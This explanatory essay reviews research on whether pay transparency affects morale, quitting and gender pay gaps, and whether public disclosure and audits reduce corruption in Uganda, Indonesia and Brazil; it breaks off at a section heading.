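*The Morale Effects of Pay Inequality* (Breza, Kaur and Shamdasani, 2018) studied full-time manufacturing workers for a month. Each worker had two teammates, who were the only other people at the factory making the same product, such as rope or brooms. Teammates sat together but worked separately. In some randomly chosen teams, everyone received the same flat daily wage, while in others, workers who had been more productive at the start were paid more.

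Where workers could not easily see how much their teammates produced, unequal pay cut output by 0.45 standard deviations, enough to move a typical worker from the 50th percentile to about the 33rd. Attendance fell by 18 percentage points. Workers on unequal pay also became worse at cooperating, even when cooperating was in their own interest.

A research note on *The Morale Effects of Pay Inequality* reports that the effects of unequal pay disappeared completely when workers could clearly see that their better-paid teammates produced more. Breza and colleagues found that workers reduced their effort more when their better-paid teammates had been only slightly more productive.

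This suggests that seeing pay alone may hurt more than seeing it with the reasons for it. Most disclosure provides only the figure. The Sacramento Bee's users could see that a colleague earned $8,000 more, but not whether she had taken on extra duties. An AI system that infers someone's salary from scattered public data would usually leave out the reasons too.

The experiment covered one month in one factory, so it cannot establish that its result holds for workplaces in general. The workers also judged their teammates' output for themselves, so the experiment does not show whether an employer's explanation of pay differences would work. University staff, for example, might not believe a memo explaining salaries. The project summary published by IZA, a labour economics institute, says only that firms "might" be able to pay people unequally without harming morale if productivity and pay rules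 are transparent. Productivity is difficult to make transparent in many jobs, because measuring what a nurse or a personnel manager contributes is much harder than counting brooms.

Research on American academics gives the idea some support outside factories. Gutierrez, Obloj and Zenger (2025), in *Pay transparency and productivity*, followed about 20,000 academics as states put public university salaries online at different times. They found no fall in average research output. Academics who turned out to be overpaid for their research record produced 5–13% more afterwards, while underpaid ones produced slightly less. According to the Strategic Management Society's *Pay transparency doesn't lower productivity*, academics responded to whether pay matched performance, not just to whether they earned more or less than colleagues.

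This fits the Indian result, because academics can look up each other's publications. But the researchers measured output by articles, books and awards, and had no data on teaching or university service. Some of the people they classed as overpaid may have been paid more for that work. Among underpaid academics, tenured full professors reduced their output most and assistant professors hardly at all. Assistant professors who publish less risk being denied tenure, so output may be a poor measure of how people in insecure jobs feel.

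### Leaving for better pay

Workers who become less satisfied after seeing colleagues' pay may still benefit from knowing it. Suppose a technician on $50,000 discovers that colleagues with the same job earn $56,000. If she is surveyed the following week, she will say she is unhappy. If she moves six months later to an employer that pays $56,000, she may be glad she found out, but the survey will have recorded only her initial unhappiness. The Indian workers were more clearly harmed, since people on a daily wage usually lose money when they stay at home.

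Card and colleagues checked campus directories about two and a half years later to see which of the Californian staff had left. Staff who had said they were very likely to look for a new job were 19.5 percentage points more likely to have left, so their stated intentions did predict departures. In the lowest-paid quarter of each department, people who had received the email were 2.3 points more likely to have left than the comparison group, but this difference could be due to chance. A severe recession had made new jobs scarce, and many people in the comparison group had probably heard about the website by then, which may have made any effect harder to detect. The directories also did not show whether the people who left found better pay.

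Evidence from a large American retailer suggests that comparing their pay with colleagues' pay makes people quit. Dube, Giuliano and Leonard (2019), in *Fairness and Frictions*, studied arbitrary differences in its workers' wages. Workers were more likely to leave when their peers earned more than they did, but their own raise made little difference if their peers got a similar one. Someone who cared only about finding the best wage would compare her pay with what other employers offer, whatever her colleagues earned, so the retail workers seem to have cared about fairness as well.

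Norway's tax lists went online in 2001, allowing a test across a whole country. Rege and Solli (2015) studied job moves after the change. Their main finding, as reported by Carvalho and Vattø (2025) in *Does Tax Transparency Influence Wage Setting?*, was that, relative to higher earners, lower-earning workers became more likely to leave their jobs and their wages grew faster. If the lists caused both changes, some of the people they made unhappy may also have ended up with more money.

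In *Rank and Job Search*, Buntrock (2014) criticised an early version of Rege and Solli's work for comparing colleagues' total incomes, including money from outside the job, instead of their wages. This is less of a problem because the tax lists did not show wages separately either. Carvalho and Vattø also found that the published incomes matched wages closely except at the very top and bottom, so most Norwegians could have used the lists to get a reasonable idea of how their pay ranked among colleagues whose names they knew.

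Carvalho and Vattø's results suggest that workers benefited mainly by changing employer. After 2001 women's wages rose relative to men's, mostly among women who changed firms. But over three years, women's chance of leaving their employer rose by 1.6 percentage points relative to men's, after adjusting for earlier trends, while their chance of moving directly to another employer rose by only 0.8 points. The remaining departures could include women who became unemployed, returned to education or chose to stay at home.

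In American employment records, Buntrock found that workers with low pay for their firm were more likely to leave, and that those who left gained more than similarly ranked workers who stayed. People often quit only once they have a better offer, so those who stayed might not have gained as much by leaving. Buntrock's initial analysis counted a move as voluntary only if the person had work in every quarter of that year and the next, which excluded anyone who quit in anger and then spent months looking for a job.

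## Do open salaries close pay gaps, and who pays for it?

Changing jobs is a slow and risky way to fix unfair pay, and many governments hope transparency will let workers fix it without leaving. Supporters often cite Lilly Ledbetter, an American factory supervisor who learned from a colleague's secret note that she earned less than he did for the same work. She sued her employer, and in 2009 Congress passed a law in her name that gave workers more time to bring such cases.

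Cullen finds that 71% of OECD countries have introduced pay transparency policies since 2000. Cullen concludes in a review that most of these policies narrowed pay gaps between coworkers but also lowered average wages. Employers bargain harder when a raise for one worker gives everyone else a reason to ask for the same.

### What the laws let workers see

Most pay transparency laws are horizontal, meaning they cover the pay of peers in the same firm. In Germany, staff at firms with more than 200 employees can ask for pay statistics for their occupation, broken down by sex. Fourteen countries make employers report their internal gender pay gap, and 20 US states bar employers from punishing workers who discuss their pay.

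Other laws are vertical, covering people at different levels. The United States and Britain require listed companies to publish how their chief executive's pay compares with that of ordinary employees. A junior accountant can learn very little from this comparison about how much her next promotion would raise her pay. She could learn more from the pay grids that many public employers use, but Cullen found no direct evidence on the effects of publishing them.

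Cross-firm transparency shows workers what other employers pay, for example by requiring a salary in every job advertisement.

Some laws fit more than one of these descriptions. Britain publishes each large employer's overall gender pay gap, which job seekers can use to compare employers. But an airline may have a large gap because most of its pilots are men, even if it pays male and female pilots the same. Outsiders who don't know how jobs are divided between men and women will find the figure hard to interpret, so Cullen counts the British law as mainly horizontal.

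### Smaller gaps, mostly through men's pay

Researchers have studied how several horizontal laws affected the gap between men's and women's pay.

| Where | What became visible | Gender pay gap | Whose pay changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | Average pay by sex and occupation, shown to staff | 13% smaller | Men's grew more slowly |
| Britain | Each large employer's overall gap, shown to everyone | Smaller | Men's grew more slowly |
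| Canadian universities | Individual salaries, shown to everyone | 20–30% smaller | At least partly men's, which grew more slowly |
| Austria | Average pay by sex and occupational group, shown to staff | No detectable change | Neither |

The Danish law covers only firms with more than 35 employees, so Bennedsen and colleagues compared firms just above that size with firms just below it. According to Cullen, average wages in the larger firms fell by 2.8% relative to the smaller ones. Marginal Revolution's *Do pay transparency laws raise wages?* (2023) quotes an article which says that the gender gap shrank only because the law curbed men's wages, and that studies of Britain's 2018 law reached similar conclusions.

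A small change in men's pay can change the pay gap a lot. Suppose men earn 100 and women earn 85, a gap of 15%. If men's pay were 97.8 instead, the gap would be about 13.1%. A government could truthfully announce that it had cut the gap by about 13%, even though women's pay had not risen.

The firms covered by the Danish law saved money on wages, but a year after it took effect, their sales per employee were 2.7% lower and their profits were unchanged. Staff may have worked less hard because they had seen the figures or because their pay was growing more slowly.

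In Canada, provinces let the public look up individual academics' salaries. According to Carvalho and Vattø, Baker and colleagues found that this cut the gender pay gap by 1.2–2 percentage points. That is 20–30% of the gap that remained after the researchers adjusted for other differences between the men and women. Carvalho and Vattø list this study among those in which transparency held wages down.

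Studies of the Austrian law by Böheim and Gust and by Gulyas and colleagues found no detectable effect on the gender pay gap. This is surprising because staff in Austria and Denmark receive similar information about average pay. It may be because unions negotiate many workers' pay, which leaves individuals less room to use what they learn and employers less room to respond.

### How public pay can make employers bargain harder

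Suppose a firm has nine employees who each earn 20 an hour. A tenth person, whose work would be worth 30 an hour to the firm, asks for 25. If pay is secret, the firm gains 5 an hour by hiring her, so it agrees. If pay is public, the other nine find out and ask for 25 as well. The firm would then gain 5 an hour from the new worker but pay 9 × 5 = 45 more to the others, so it refuses.

The refusal is also easier to believe when pay is public. An employer who says "I'd have to give everyone else a raise too" could be bluffing if pay is secret, but with public pay the worker can see that the claim is true and has less reason to hold out for more.

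Cullen and Pakzad-Hurson (2023) modeled this idea formally in *Equilibrium Effects of Pay Transparency*. Each worker is worth *v* to the employer, and only the employer knows *v*. The employer secretly sets the highest wage it will accept. Each worker, who knows the lowest wage she would work for, then asks for a wage. If she asks for more than the employer's maximum, she is not hired. With probability τ, workers who are hired later learn what their peers earn and can then ask for a new wage.

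When pay is completely secret (τ = 0), the employer's best limit is *v*, because it profits from any worker who asks for less than she is worth, and other workers won't learn her pay. Workers who ask for a lot and are hired keep what they asked for.

When pay is completely open (τ = 1), all workers immediately learn the employer's limit and demand it, so the limit becomes everyone's wage. A limit equal to *v* would leave no profit, so the employer sets a lower one.

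To see how much lower, suppose *v* is 30 and there are 30 potential workers. One would work for 1 an hour, another for 2, and so on up to 30. A wage of 25 attracts 25 workers at a profit of 5 each, or 125 in total. The most profitable wage is 15, which attracts only 15 workers but earns the firm 15 on each, or 225 in total.

Between these extremes, raising τ lowers wages in two ways. The employer lowers the maximum it will pay, because other workers are more likely to learn of a high wage and ask for it too. New workers also ask for less at first, because they would rather get the job and ask for more once they know what others earn. Expected wages fall and expected profits rise, even if nobody becomes resentful or works less hard.

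The model does not apply to every workplace. If a union has already agreed a pay scale, individual workers have little bargaining power to lose. A firm can also avoid giving everyone a raise if it can convince staff that the new worker's job is different, perhaps by giving her a different title. But the model shows why seeing others' pay may help one person without helping everyone. Ledbetter's employer set her pay without expecting her to see that note, while an employer who knows that everyone will see the figures can set pay with that in mind.

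### What happened when Americans could talk about pay

Cullen and Pakzad-Hurson tested the model on US state laws that cover all private-sector workers and protect those who tell colleagues their pay or ask about colleagues' pay. The 13 laws, passed between 2004 and 2016, were associated with a fall in wages of about 2%, according to the article quoted by Marginal Revolution. That is $1,000 a year for someone earning $50,000. The fall was smaller among workers with little individual bargaining power, as the model predicts.

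An effect of 2% may seem large for laws that do not publish anything, since most people dislike asking colleagues about their pay. Employers seem to have become less strict about secrecy, which may help explain this. In states that passed such laws between 2010 and 2018, the share of private-sector workers who said their employer prevented them from discussing pay fell from 33% to 10%, while it fell only modestly in other states. In the model, employers also respond to the risk that workers will talk, so wages can fall before many workers have learned what their colleagues earn. Cullen says that researchers need better evidence on how much these policies change what workers know.

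Cullen compared nine studies of transparency policies in five countries to see whether the same thing happens elsewhere. Wages tended to fall where the gender gap narrowed more. Collective agreements covered a large share of workers in the places where wages hardly changed.

This pattern is weaker evidence for the model than it appears. If a law slows men's pay growth without affecting women's pay, the gap and the average wage both fall, whatever the employer's reason. Nine studies are also too few to rule out other differences between the countries as the cause. The American result is more informative because it covers workers of both sexes and the effect varied with bargaining power as the model predicts.

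### When the public can see the figures

Pressure from outside the workplace may also lead employers to cut pay. In *Does Transparency Lead to Pay Compression?* (2017), Mas studied a California requirement that cities post their employees' salaries online. Cities that had not already posted salaries cut their top managers' pay relative to cities that had, and many more of these managers left.

Bargaining with other staff is unlikely to be the main reason for these cuts, since a city has only one manager and few others can demand the same salary. Mas thought voters' dislike of high pay explained the cuts better than the correction of excessive pay. Cities with higher salaries made larger cuts, but cities that seemed to be overpaying, given their characteristics, did not. Residents may save on salary but then lose an experienced manager, so whether they benefit depends on how well the replacement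 does the job.

Obloj and Zenger found a different trade-off when US states made academics' salaries easy to look up. Pay became more equal overall and also fairer, in that men and women with similar records earned more similar amounts. But it depended less on how much research people produced. A dean who wants to give a productive chemist an extra $10,000 may decide that the raise isn't worth having to explain to the rest of the department.

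The weaker link between pay and research output could partly be an improvement, since that measure leaves out teaching. But if universities reduced the reward for research only to avoid arguments, the greater equality came at the expense of the most productive researchers.

### Norway's tax lists raised women's pay

Norway's searchable tax lists are an exception to the pattern so far, in which transparency seems to narrow pay gaps by holding somebody's pay down. In a February 2026 paper, Carvalho and Vattø estimate that the lists cut the gender pay gap within firms by 2.2 percentage points, or 8.7%, because women's wages rose.

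The data cover Norwegians aged 25 to 60 in full-time work from 1997 to 2006. The study compares men and women at the same firm, so a boom in an industry that employs many women would not by itself distort the result. The pay gap within firms was stable before the tax lists went online in 2001 and narrowed afterwards, most of all in industries where it had been widest. In mining, where women earned 37.4% less than men, the gap fell by 4.6 percentage points. In education, which had the smallest gap, it fell by 1.3 points.

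The researchers also compared towns where clubs had sold printed tax lists before 2001 with towns where they had not. Women's wages rose 1.2% more, relative to men's, in the towns without lists. There was no such difference in men's wages, which is the main evidence that men did not pay for the narrower gap. But the comparison would miss any slowdown in men's pay that affected the whole country equally.

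The gap also narrowed by about 0.9 points in towns that already had printed lists. Online lists may have contributed, since they made it easier to look up people in other places. But part of this change may have had another cause, in which case the 2.2-point estimate is too high. The timing also suggests another cause. The average gap within groups of similar coworkers fell from about 26.6% to 25.6% in 2001, but the lists only went online that autumn, after employers had paid most of the year's wages.

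The estimate shrinks further when Carvalho and Vattø follow the same people over time. Three years after the change, the pay of women who had been at their firm in 2000 had grown only 0.56% more than that of their male colleagues, after subtracting the usual difference in pay growth between men and women. They measured that difference in another group of workers followed from 1997, before the lists went online. A version of the main analysis that also accounts for differences between individuals gives a larger effect, 2.7 points, but it assumes that an earlier widening of the gap would have continued. Because the estimates vary this much, the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

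For women who stayed at the same firm, the relative gain after three years was 0.36%, which could be due to chance. The gain was 0.6 percentage points larger for women who changed firms. Among workers generally, wages for those in the bottom tenth of their firm's pay scale grew 3.6% faster than for those near the middle. But this does not explain the result for women, because the gender gap narrowed by about as much after the researchers adjusted for position on the pay scale.

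The Norwegian lists raised women's pay when the Danish averages did not, most likely because Danish workers saw pay only in their own firms, while Norwegians could look up anyone whose name they knew. The lists did not name employers, but a worker would know where her friends and former colleagues worked. Caldwell and Harmon, whose research Cullen describes, found that people who hear about other jobs through former coworkers use the information to negotiate raises and move to better-paid work. If a worker can leave for a better offer, her employer cannot hold down her wage just by pointing to what her colleagues earn.

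Union agreements are also common in Norway, which may have limited how hard employers could bargain in response. But firms had some freedom to set pay, since about two-thirds of the variation in Norwegian wages was between people at the same firm.

Norway achieved this by making everyone's finances public, which affected happiness and privacy in the ways critics had feared. Governments could give workers the same benefit by publishing what each job pays instead of what each person earns.

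### Putting pay in job advertisements

Many workers do not know what they could earn elsewhere. Only 30–40% of American job advertisements state the pay, according to research that Cullen reviews, and just 23% of recent hires had a clear idea of the pay when they first interviewed. In Germany, low-paid workers underestimated what they would earn at another firm, probably because they based their guesses on their current wage. Such workers have the most to gain from seeing what other firms offer.

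Slovakia has required employers to put an expected salary in every job advertisement since May 2018. The share of advertisements that did so rose from between 10% and 60%, depending on the job, to above 90% for every type of job. Skoda found that applicants then applied for a wider range of jobs and industries, and that people hired after the reform earned 3% more than those hired before. The increase was largest in the occupations where advertisements had been least likely to state pay, which suggests that the law caused at least some of it, although wages often rise over time anyway.

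Austria requires job advertisements to state a minimum wage offer, and Colorado requires them to give a pay range. Studies of the two laws found similar effects. In Colorado, advertised salaries rose by about 3%. But this estimate comes only from employers who already stated pay before the law, and it measures advertised rather than actual pay.

Cullen and two colleagues asked 1,630 employers on an American recruitment site how giving a pay range would affect wages for a job they were about to advertise. About 33% expected wages to rise, 65% expected no change, and fewer than 2% expected a fall. Over half thought a pay range would attract better applicants.

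Information about other employers' offers can also narrow the gender gap without lowering men's pay. Roussille found that on Hired.com, a recruitment site for engineers, offers to women rose by 2.6% after they learned the median offer that other candidates had received, enough to close the site's gender gap. Engineers were in a good position to ask for more, so a cleaner with few other job options might not get the same result.

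Employers also learn from each other's advertisements. About a third of those in the recruitment-site survey said they used posted ranges to set their own. When a large payroll company let its clients see what other employers paid for the same job, wages at those clients rose by 1–2% overall and by more than 6% for new hires in low-skilled jobs, who were also more likely to stay. Employers moved towards the market median, so some new hires no longer got unusually high salaries, but those whose employers had been offering too little were paid more. Sharing pay information could also help employers keep wages down, and US law forbids firms from discussing salaries directly with competitors because they could collude.

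AI tools that estimate salaries could spread pay information much further, including to workers whose governments do not require disclosure. A tool that shows a nurse what five nearby hospitals pay could help her in the same way as Slovakia's advertisements. But it could also estimate what the nurse beside her earns. Employers who expect their staff to have such estimates have the same reason to refuse individual raises as they would under a disclosure law. The two effects push wages in opposite directions, and no study has measured them together for AI estimates.

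### The European directive

The EU's Pay Transparency Directive, adopted in 2023, combines horizontal and cross-firm transparency. Employers must tell applicants the starting pay or pay range for a job, and workers can ask for the average pay of men and women who do the same work or work of equal value. Larger employers must also report their gender pay gaps, and those that cannot justify a large gap must review their pay with workers' representatives. Women's hourly pay in the EU is 11.1% below men's, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission calls on Member States to enforce Pay Transparency Directive* (2026).

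Governments had until 7 June 2026 to write these rules into national law. Trusaic's *EU Pay Transparency Directive* (2026) reports that only Slovakia, Italy, Lithuania and Malta did so in time. Greece passed its law in July, and the main duties took effect there on 1 November. In September, 22 of the 27 member states had still not fully adopted the rules, according to Euractiv's *Règles de transparence salariale* (2026).

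Some governments are late, while others object to the directive. Sweden voted against it, has paused work on the law and wants to renegotiate, because it considers the rules burdensome and at odds with its own way of promoting equal pay, according to an article on Mondaq. The Netherlands and Denmark planned to start in January 2027. Austria, where researchers found that the existing law had no detectable effect, had no federal draft by 20 November and had implemented the directive only for the public services of five states (Deloitte's *EU Pay Transparency Directive Legal Tracker* (2026)).

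The European Commission refused in May to delay the pay transparency directive, according to the law firm King & Spalding. It can take governments to court for missing the deadline. In September it began proceedings over missed deadlines on several directives, including those on human trafficking and the right to repair, but the list in The Brussels Times' *EU targets majority of member states for missed deadlines on key reforms* (2026) did not include pay transparency.

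The evidence does not show clearly how the directive will affect wages. Denmark's experience suggests that telling staff what their coworkers earn could reduce average pay by 2–3%, while Slovakia's suggests that stating pay in job advertisements could raise it by about as much. These effects may not cancel out, because the advertisements mainly help people who are willing to change jobs. A woman who cannot leave her town, or whose skills are useful to only one local employer, could get the slower wage growth without the better offers.

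The benefit may also be smaller in countries that already had some of the rules. Slovakia and Lithuania, two of the first to adopt the directive, already required employers to state pay in job advertisements, so wages there could change little further even if the requirement works well.

Employers' first gender gap reports are due in June 2027, according to Simpson and Dian-Hansell's *The Transposition Deadline Has Passed And Most Member States Missed It*. Delays in adopting the rules will let researchers compare countries that adopted them at different times, but governments chose whether to delay, and those that did may differ in how unions and employers set pay. Comparing firms just above and just below the size at which reporting becomes compulsory would be more reliable. Researchers will also need to publish men's and women's wages separately, because the gap can narrow either when women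 get raises or when men miss them.

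## Does exposing officials reduce corruption?

California cities cut some managers' pay after residents could look it up, even though those salaries were legal. Supporters of open government hope for a larger effect on officials who break the law, expecting them to steal less once others can see where public money goes. Much of this hope comes from a newspaper campaign in Uganda.

### Uganda's missing school grants

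In the mid-1990s Uganda's central government paid primary schools a grant for each pupil to cover costs other than wages. Its budget records showed the money going out regularly, but when researchers asked the schools, they found that most had received nothing. The local officials and politicians who were supposed to pass the grants on had kept most of the money, and schools in poorer areas had lost the most.

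The government responded by publishing the amounts it sent to each district every month, in national newspapers and their local-language editions. Reinikka and Svensson report in *Fighting Corruption to Improve Schooling* that the average school received 24% of its grant in 1995 and 82% in 2001. About 30% of schools still got less than two-thirds of what the government owed them.

The published figures were useful because a head teacher could compare them with the school's own accounts. In 2001 a school was entitled to 5,000 shillings a year for each pupil in the first three grades and 8,100 for each older pupil. A school with 300 younger and 200 older pupils was therefore due 3.12 million shillings. If the newspaper reported that the district had received its money, but only 700,000 shillings had reached the school, the head teacher could tell roughly how much was missing and which office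 to ask.

However, other things changed in the same years. The government abolished primary school fees in 1997, and the average school almost doubled in size between 1995 and 2001. The central government had also learned that grants were disappearing, so local officials may have expected closer supervision regardless of what the newspapers printed.

To isolate the effect of the campaign, Reinikka and Svensson used each school's distance from the nearest place that sold newspapers. Head teachers who were closer knew more about the grant rules and payment dates. The researchers used distance to predict this knowledge, so that unusually capable head teachers, who might have recovered more money anyway, would not distort the result. After adjusting for local income, they estimated:

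rise in the share of the grant received = 2.3 + 65.9 × head teacher's knowledge

At a school whose head teacher knew nothing about the grants, the estimated rise was only 2.3 percentage points. Closer supervision that helped all schools equally would have raised this figure too, so the small estimate favours the newspapers as the explanation. But its standard error is 21.1 points, so the true figure could be over 40 points, most of the average rise of 58.

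Schools near a newspaper outlet may also be nearer to the district office, where a head teacher can complain. Enrolment had not grown faster at these schools before the campaign, which makes the comparison more believable, but they might still have recovered more of their grants than other schools without the newspapers.

A replication, *Information Reduces Corruption and Improves Enrolment (But Not Schooling)*, confirmed that the campaign reduced theft. It also confirmed that enrolment rose, but only with a better measure from the original researchers' later work. It could not confirm their claim that pupils learned more. So publication probably helped get the money to schools, but may not have improved teaching by itself.

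### How to measure theft from a road

In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) avoided the problem of simultaneous reforms by running a randomised trial in 608 villages in Java, Indonesia. Each village was about to surface a dirt road with sand, rocks and gravel, using a grant from a national programme. A typical grant was about $8,800, more than the village's usual annual budget.

The people who steal from such a project also write its accounts, so Olken needed a separate estimate of what each road had cost. After construction, engineers dug ten holes at random points in the road, each 40 centimetres square, and measured the layers of material. Multiplying these measurements by the road's length and width gave the total quantities. Surveyors asked suppliers and recent buyers outside the village about prices, and asked workers what they had been paid and which jobs they had done for free.

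Some material always goes missing honestly, for instance when sand blows off a truck. Olken's team therefore built four 60-metre test roads, measured everything that went into them, and had engineers dig holes in them later. This showed how much the engineers would fail to find in a road where nobody had stolen anything. Missing spending was then:

missing spending = log(reported cost) − log(estimated cost)

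For small gaps, this is close to the percentage difference. If a village reported spending 80 million rupiah on a road that the engineers valued at 63 million, the result would be 0.24, or about 24%, the average in the study.

Almost all of the missing money came from officials billing for more rock and gravel than they used. They reported the prices accurately. Inflated prices would have been easier to catch, because anyone can ask a supplier what gravel costs, while checking the quantity means digging up the road.

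### What certain audits changed

Villages in the programme normally had about a 4% chance of a top-down audit, an inspection by officials who can impose or trigger penalties. Olken randomly selected some areas, and every village in them learned before construction began that government auditors would definitely come. The auditors would present their findings at an open village meeting.

Missing spending was 27.7% in the villages without this warning and 19.2% in those with it, so the certainty of an audit cut it by 8.5 percentage points, or about 30%. Most versions of the analysis give a reduction of around eight or nine points, but one gives 4.8 points, which could be due to chance. Villages that auditors had already visited during construction did no better than those still waiting for their only visit, so the threat of an audit seems to have mattered more than anything the auditors corrected.

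The audits were probably worth the money. Each cost about $335 and reduced theft by an estimated $468.

Yet nearly a fifth of the money was still missing in villages that were certain to be audited. One reason is that being seen is only part of the risk an official takes:

expected cost of stealing = chance that someone sees × chance that they act on it × penalty

Suppose a penalty costs an official $1,000, but only 5% of the thefts that auditors see lead to one. Raising the chance of an audit from 4% to 100% then raises the expected penalty for stealing from $2 to $50, so an official who could take $200 would still profit on average. If half of the thefts that auditors see led to a penalty, the expected penalty with certain audits would be $500, and an official who took $200 would lose money on average.

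The auditors reported problems in 90% of villages, but these were mostly breaches of procedure. Half of the villages had not kept their expenditure ledger properly, and 38% had not followed the rules for choosing suppliers. A missing receipt for 300 sacks of cement is suspicious, but it doesn't prove that anyone stole them, and prosecutors rarely charged village officials. Most officials had more to fear from having to return money in front of their neighbours or losing the next election than from prosecution.

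Some corruption also seems to have moved into hiring. The auditors checked the accounts and the road, but not who got the jobs. In audited villages, relatives of village officials became 8 percentage points more likely to have paid work on the road, and relatives of the project's head became 14 points more likely. These increases are large, since only 30% of households had such work.

Olken considers the evidence of favouritism suggestive but not conclusive. Officials' relatives were more likely to get the better-paid skilled jobs. There was also no clear sign that officials who expected an audit hired more people with wide social connections, as they should have if they were hiring relatives because they trusted them to work hard.

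### Why villagers recovered wages but not gravel

Olken also tested bottom-up monitoring, which is scrutiny by citizens or service users who mostly cannot impose penalties themselves. All the villages already held meetings where officials had to explain their spending. But Javanese villagers consider it rude to attend without an invitation, so a village head could fill the room with supporters. In randomly chosen villages, Olken's team handed out 300 or 500 invitations before each meeting. In some, the invitations came with an anonymous comment form, and someone read out a summary of the replies at the meeting.

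The invitations brought in about 15 more people, an increase of roughly 40%. But neither they nor the comment forms measurably reduced missing spending overall. The estimated reductions of 1.5 to 3 percentage points could be due to chance. Villagers raised corruption somewhat more often, but only about 3% of meetings led to serious action, such as replacing a supplier or demanding money back.

The invitations did reduce missing wages, by 14 to 22 percentage points, but they left missing materials unchanged, and materials made up most of the cost. Olken's explanation is that a labourer who discovers that officials billed for his unpaid work can demand the money for himself. Someone who exposes missing gravel, in his view, has to confront the village head alone, while the better road benefits about 2,500 adults. Economists call this a free-rider problem because each person would rather leave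 the confrontation to somebody else.

In support of this, invitations reduced missing wages less where more of the workers came from other villages and could not attend. But villagers may also have lacked information about the gravel. They were more suspicious of corruption where officials had overstated the prices of materials, but not where larger quantities were missing, even though most of the theft was in missing quantities.

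The comment forms worked better when village officials had no control over them. When schools sent the forms home with pupils, missing spending fell by about five to nine points, although not all estimates of this drop are statistically significant. When neighbourhood heads handed them out, missing spending did not fall. Comments in those villages were more favourable even though more money was missing, so the heads had probably chosen people who would praise the project. An anonymous complaint system can therefore produce misleading results if officials choose who can complain.

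### Brazil's audit lottery

Olken's audits happened once, which gave villages little time to find out whether they could bribe the auditors. Brazil ran its audits for many years, starting in 2003. The federal government chose municipalities by public lottery and sent 10 to 15 auditors to each for a week or two to check how it had used federal money. The auditors looked for things like fake receipts, unfinished buildings and payments to firms that existed only on paper. The government put the auditors' reports online and sent them to prosecutors, the police and local councillors.

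Such a programme is hard to study because researchers can measure corruption only where auditors go. Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2017), in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, solved this by comparing municipalities drawn in the same lottery, some of which had already been audited at least once, also by chance.

Auditors found about 8% fewer acts of corruption in municipalities that had been audited before. Administrative mistakes, such as incomplete forms, did not detectably change, so mayors had not just become better at paperwork. The researchers also found no sign that mayors had switched to other kinds of corruption.

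The 8% reduction in Brazil is much smaller than the 30% reduction in Java, but the studies made different comparisons. Olken compared a guaranteed audit with an unlikely one. In Brazil, both groups faced the same official chance of a future audit, and the earlier audit probably just made mayors think another was more likely.

The comparison group had also heard about the audits. In municipalities with a local AM radio station, each additional audited neighbour was associated with 7.5% less corruption. There was no such effect in places without local media. According to an activist's blog, after police arrested the mayor of Satubinha in 2010, people saw the mayor of a neighbouring town leave in a small plane. If audits also frightened mayors who had never been audited, the 8% figure understates their total effect.

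Avis and colleagues use these results to estimate the money saved. The average municipality received 15 million reais a year in federal transfers, and in a sample of reports about 30% of the audited money had been diverted, which would be 4.5 million reais a year. An 8% reduction would save roughly 355,000 reais a year. This assumes that the amount stolen falls in proportion to the number of violations, which may be wrong if mayors stopped committing small frauds but continued large ones.

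### Courts mattered more than voters

Audits can reduce corruption by making mayors fear prosecution or losing an election, and by helping voters replace corrupt mayors with honest ones. Avis and colleagues built a model to separate these effects. They attributed 72% of the reduction in corruption to legal risk, 28% to mayors' fear of losing an election, and less than 1% to voters choosing better mayors.

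Term limits provide some evidence that fear of voters is not the main reason audits deter corruption. Brazilian mayors can serve only two terms in a row, so a second-term mayor cannot run for re-election. If fear of voters were the main deterrent, audits should have had much less effect on these mayors. Avis and colleagues found no significant difference in the effect of audits between first-term and second-term mayors.

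The audits also raised the chance of a police crackdown or a mayor's conviction by about 20%, and by 35% in municipalities with their own judicial district. In the expected-cost formula, a local judge increases the chance that someone acts on what the auditors find.

However, the split between electoral and legal effects is less certain than the precise percentages suggest. The comparison between first-term and second-term mayors is too imprecise to rule out a sizeable difference. The model's "legal" category also includes other consequences unrelated to elections, such as a damaged reputation. If a mayor stopped stealing because he feared being named on the radio, the model would attribute the change to legal punishment.

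Avis and colleagues also used the model to predict the effects of stronger enforcement. They predicted that raising the chance of an audit during a mayor's term by 10 percentage points, roughly doubling it, would cut corruption by about 15% among first-term mayors and 9% among second-term mayors. They predicted that a 10% increase in the legal penalty for each amount stolen would cut it by nearly 10% in both groups. The audit prediction is sensitive to assumptions about how mayors learn from past audits, but the two predictions together suggest that a government with few auditors could get similar results from tougher legal penalties.

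### Scorecards for Ugandan clinics

Audits are less promising where auditors, police and judges are corrupt, which is why Uganda's government published its figures in newspapers instead of sending in more inspectors. Development agencies liked the approach, and in the early 2000s the World Bank spent an estimated $85 billion on programmes inspired by community monitoring.

The most encouraging trial took place in Ugandan health clinics. *Power to the People* (Björkman and Svensson, 2009) describes how local organisations ran village meetings to help residents hold clinic staff to account. The trial covered 50 clinics and about 5,000 households, according to J-PAL's *Contrôle communautaire des services de santé de base au niveau local*. After a year, residents were monitoring the clinics more and staff seemed to be working harder. GSDRC, a development research service, summarised an early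 version of the paper and reported that clinic visits were 16% higher than in the comparison group and the child death rate was 1.7 percentage points lower.

A larger trial modelled on this one did not reproduce the main gains. *Can Citizen Pressure Be Induced to Improve Public Service Provision?* (Raffler, Posner and Parkerson, 2026) studied 187 Ugandan clinics and 7,288 nearby households. In randomly chosen communities, residents and staff saw a scorecard comparing their clinic with the district average. Each group planned improvements to the clinic, then the two met to agree on what each would do. Organisers returned every six months to check progress.

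Twenty months after the meetings, residents were not monitoring staff or using the clinics more than residents in the comparison group, and child mortality was no lower. The estimates are precise enough to rule out all but very small average effects on these outcomes.

Care improved slightly, by 0.07 standard deviations. Clinics were also 5.9 percentage points less likely to have run out of an important drug in the previous three months. This may reflect less theft, since 88% of households named health workers selling drugs on the side as an important cause of poor service. But staff may also have ordered new supplies on time.

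These improvements may have come from staff trying harder after seeing their own results, or because they felt watched by their superiors. Citizen pressure did not increase, so it cannot explain them. Local health officials could discipline staff, and the effect on care was nearly twice as large where local government officials came to the meetings. This evidence is only suggestive, because officials chose which meetings to attend and may have gone where staff were already more willing to improve.

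Patients were in a much weaker position than the head teachers in the newspaper campaign. A head teacher could work out what the school was owed, and the whole school gained if the money arrived. A mother who found no malaria medicine at the clinic could not tell whether the nurse had sold it or the national store had never sent it. Even if she knew, she could not punish the nurse. Fewer than one in five households in the treated villages had heard of the meetings.

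### Why the first clinic trial did better

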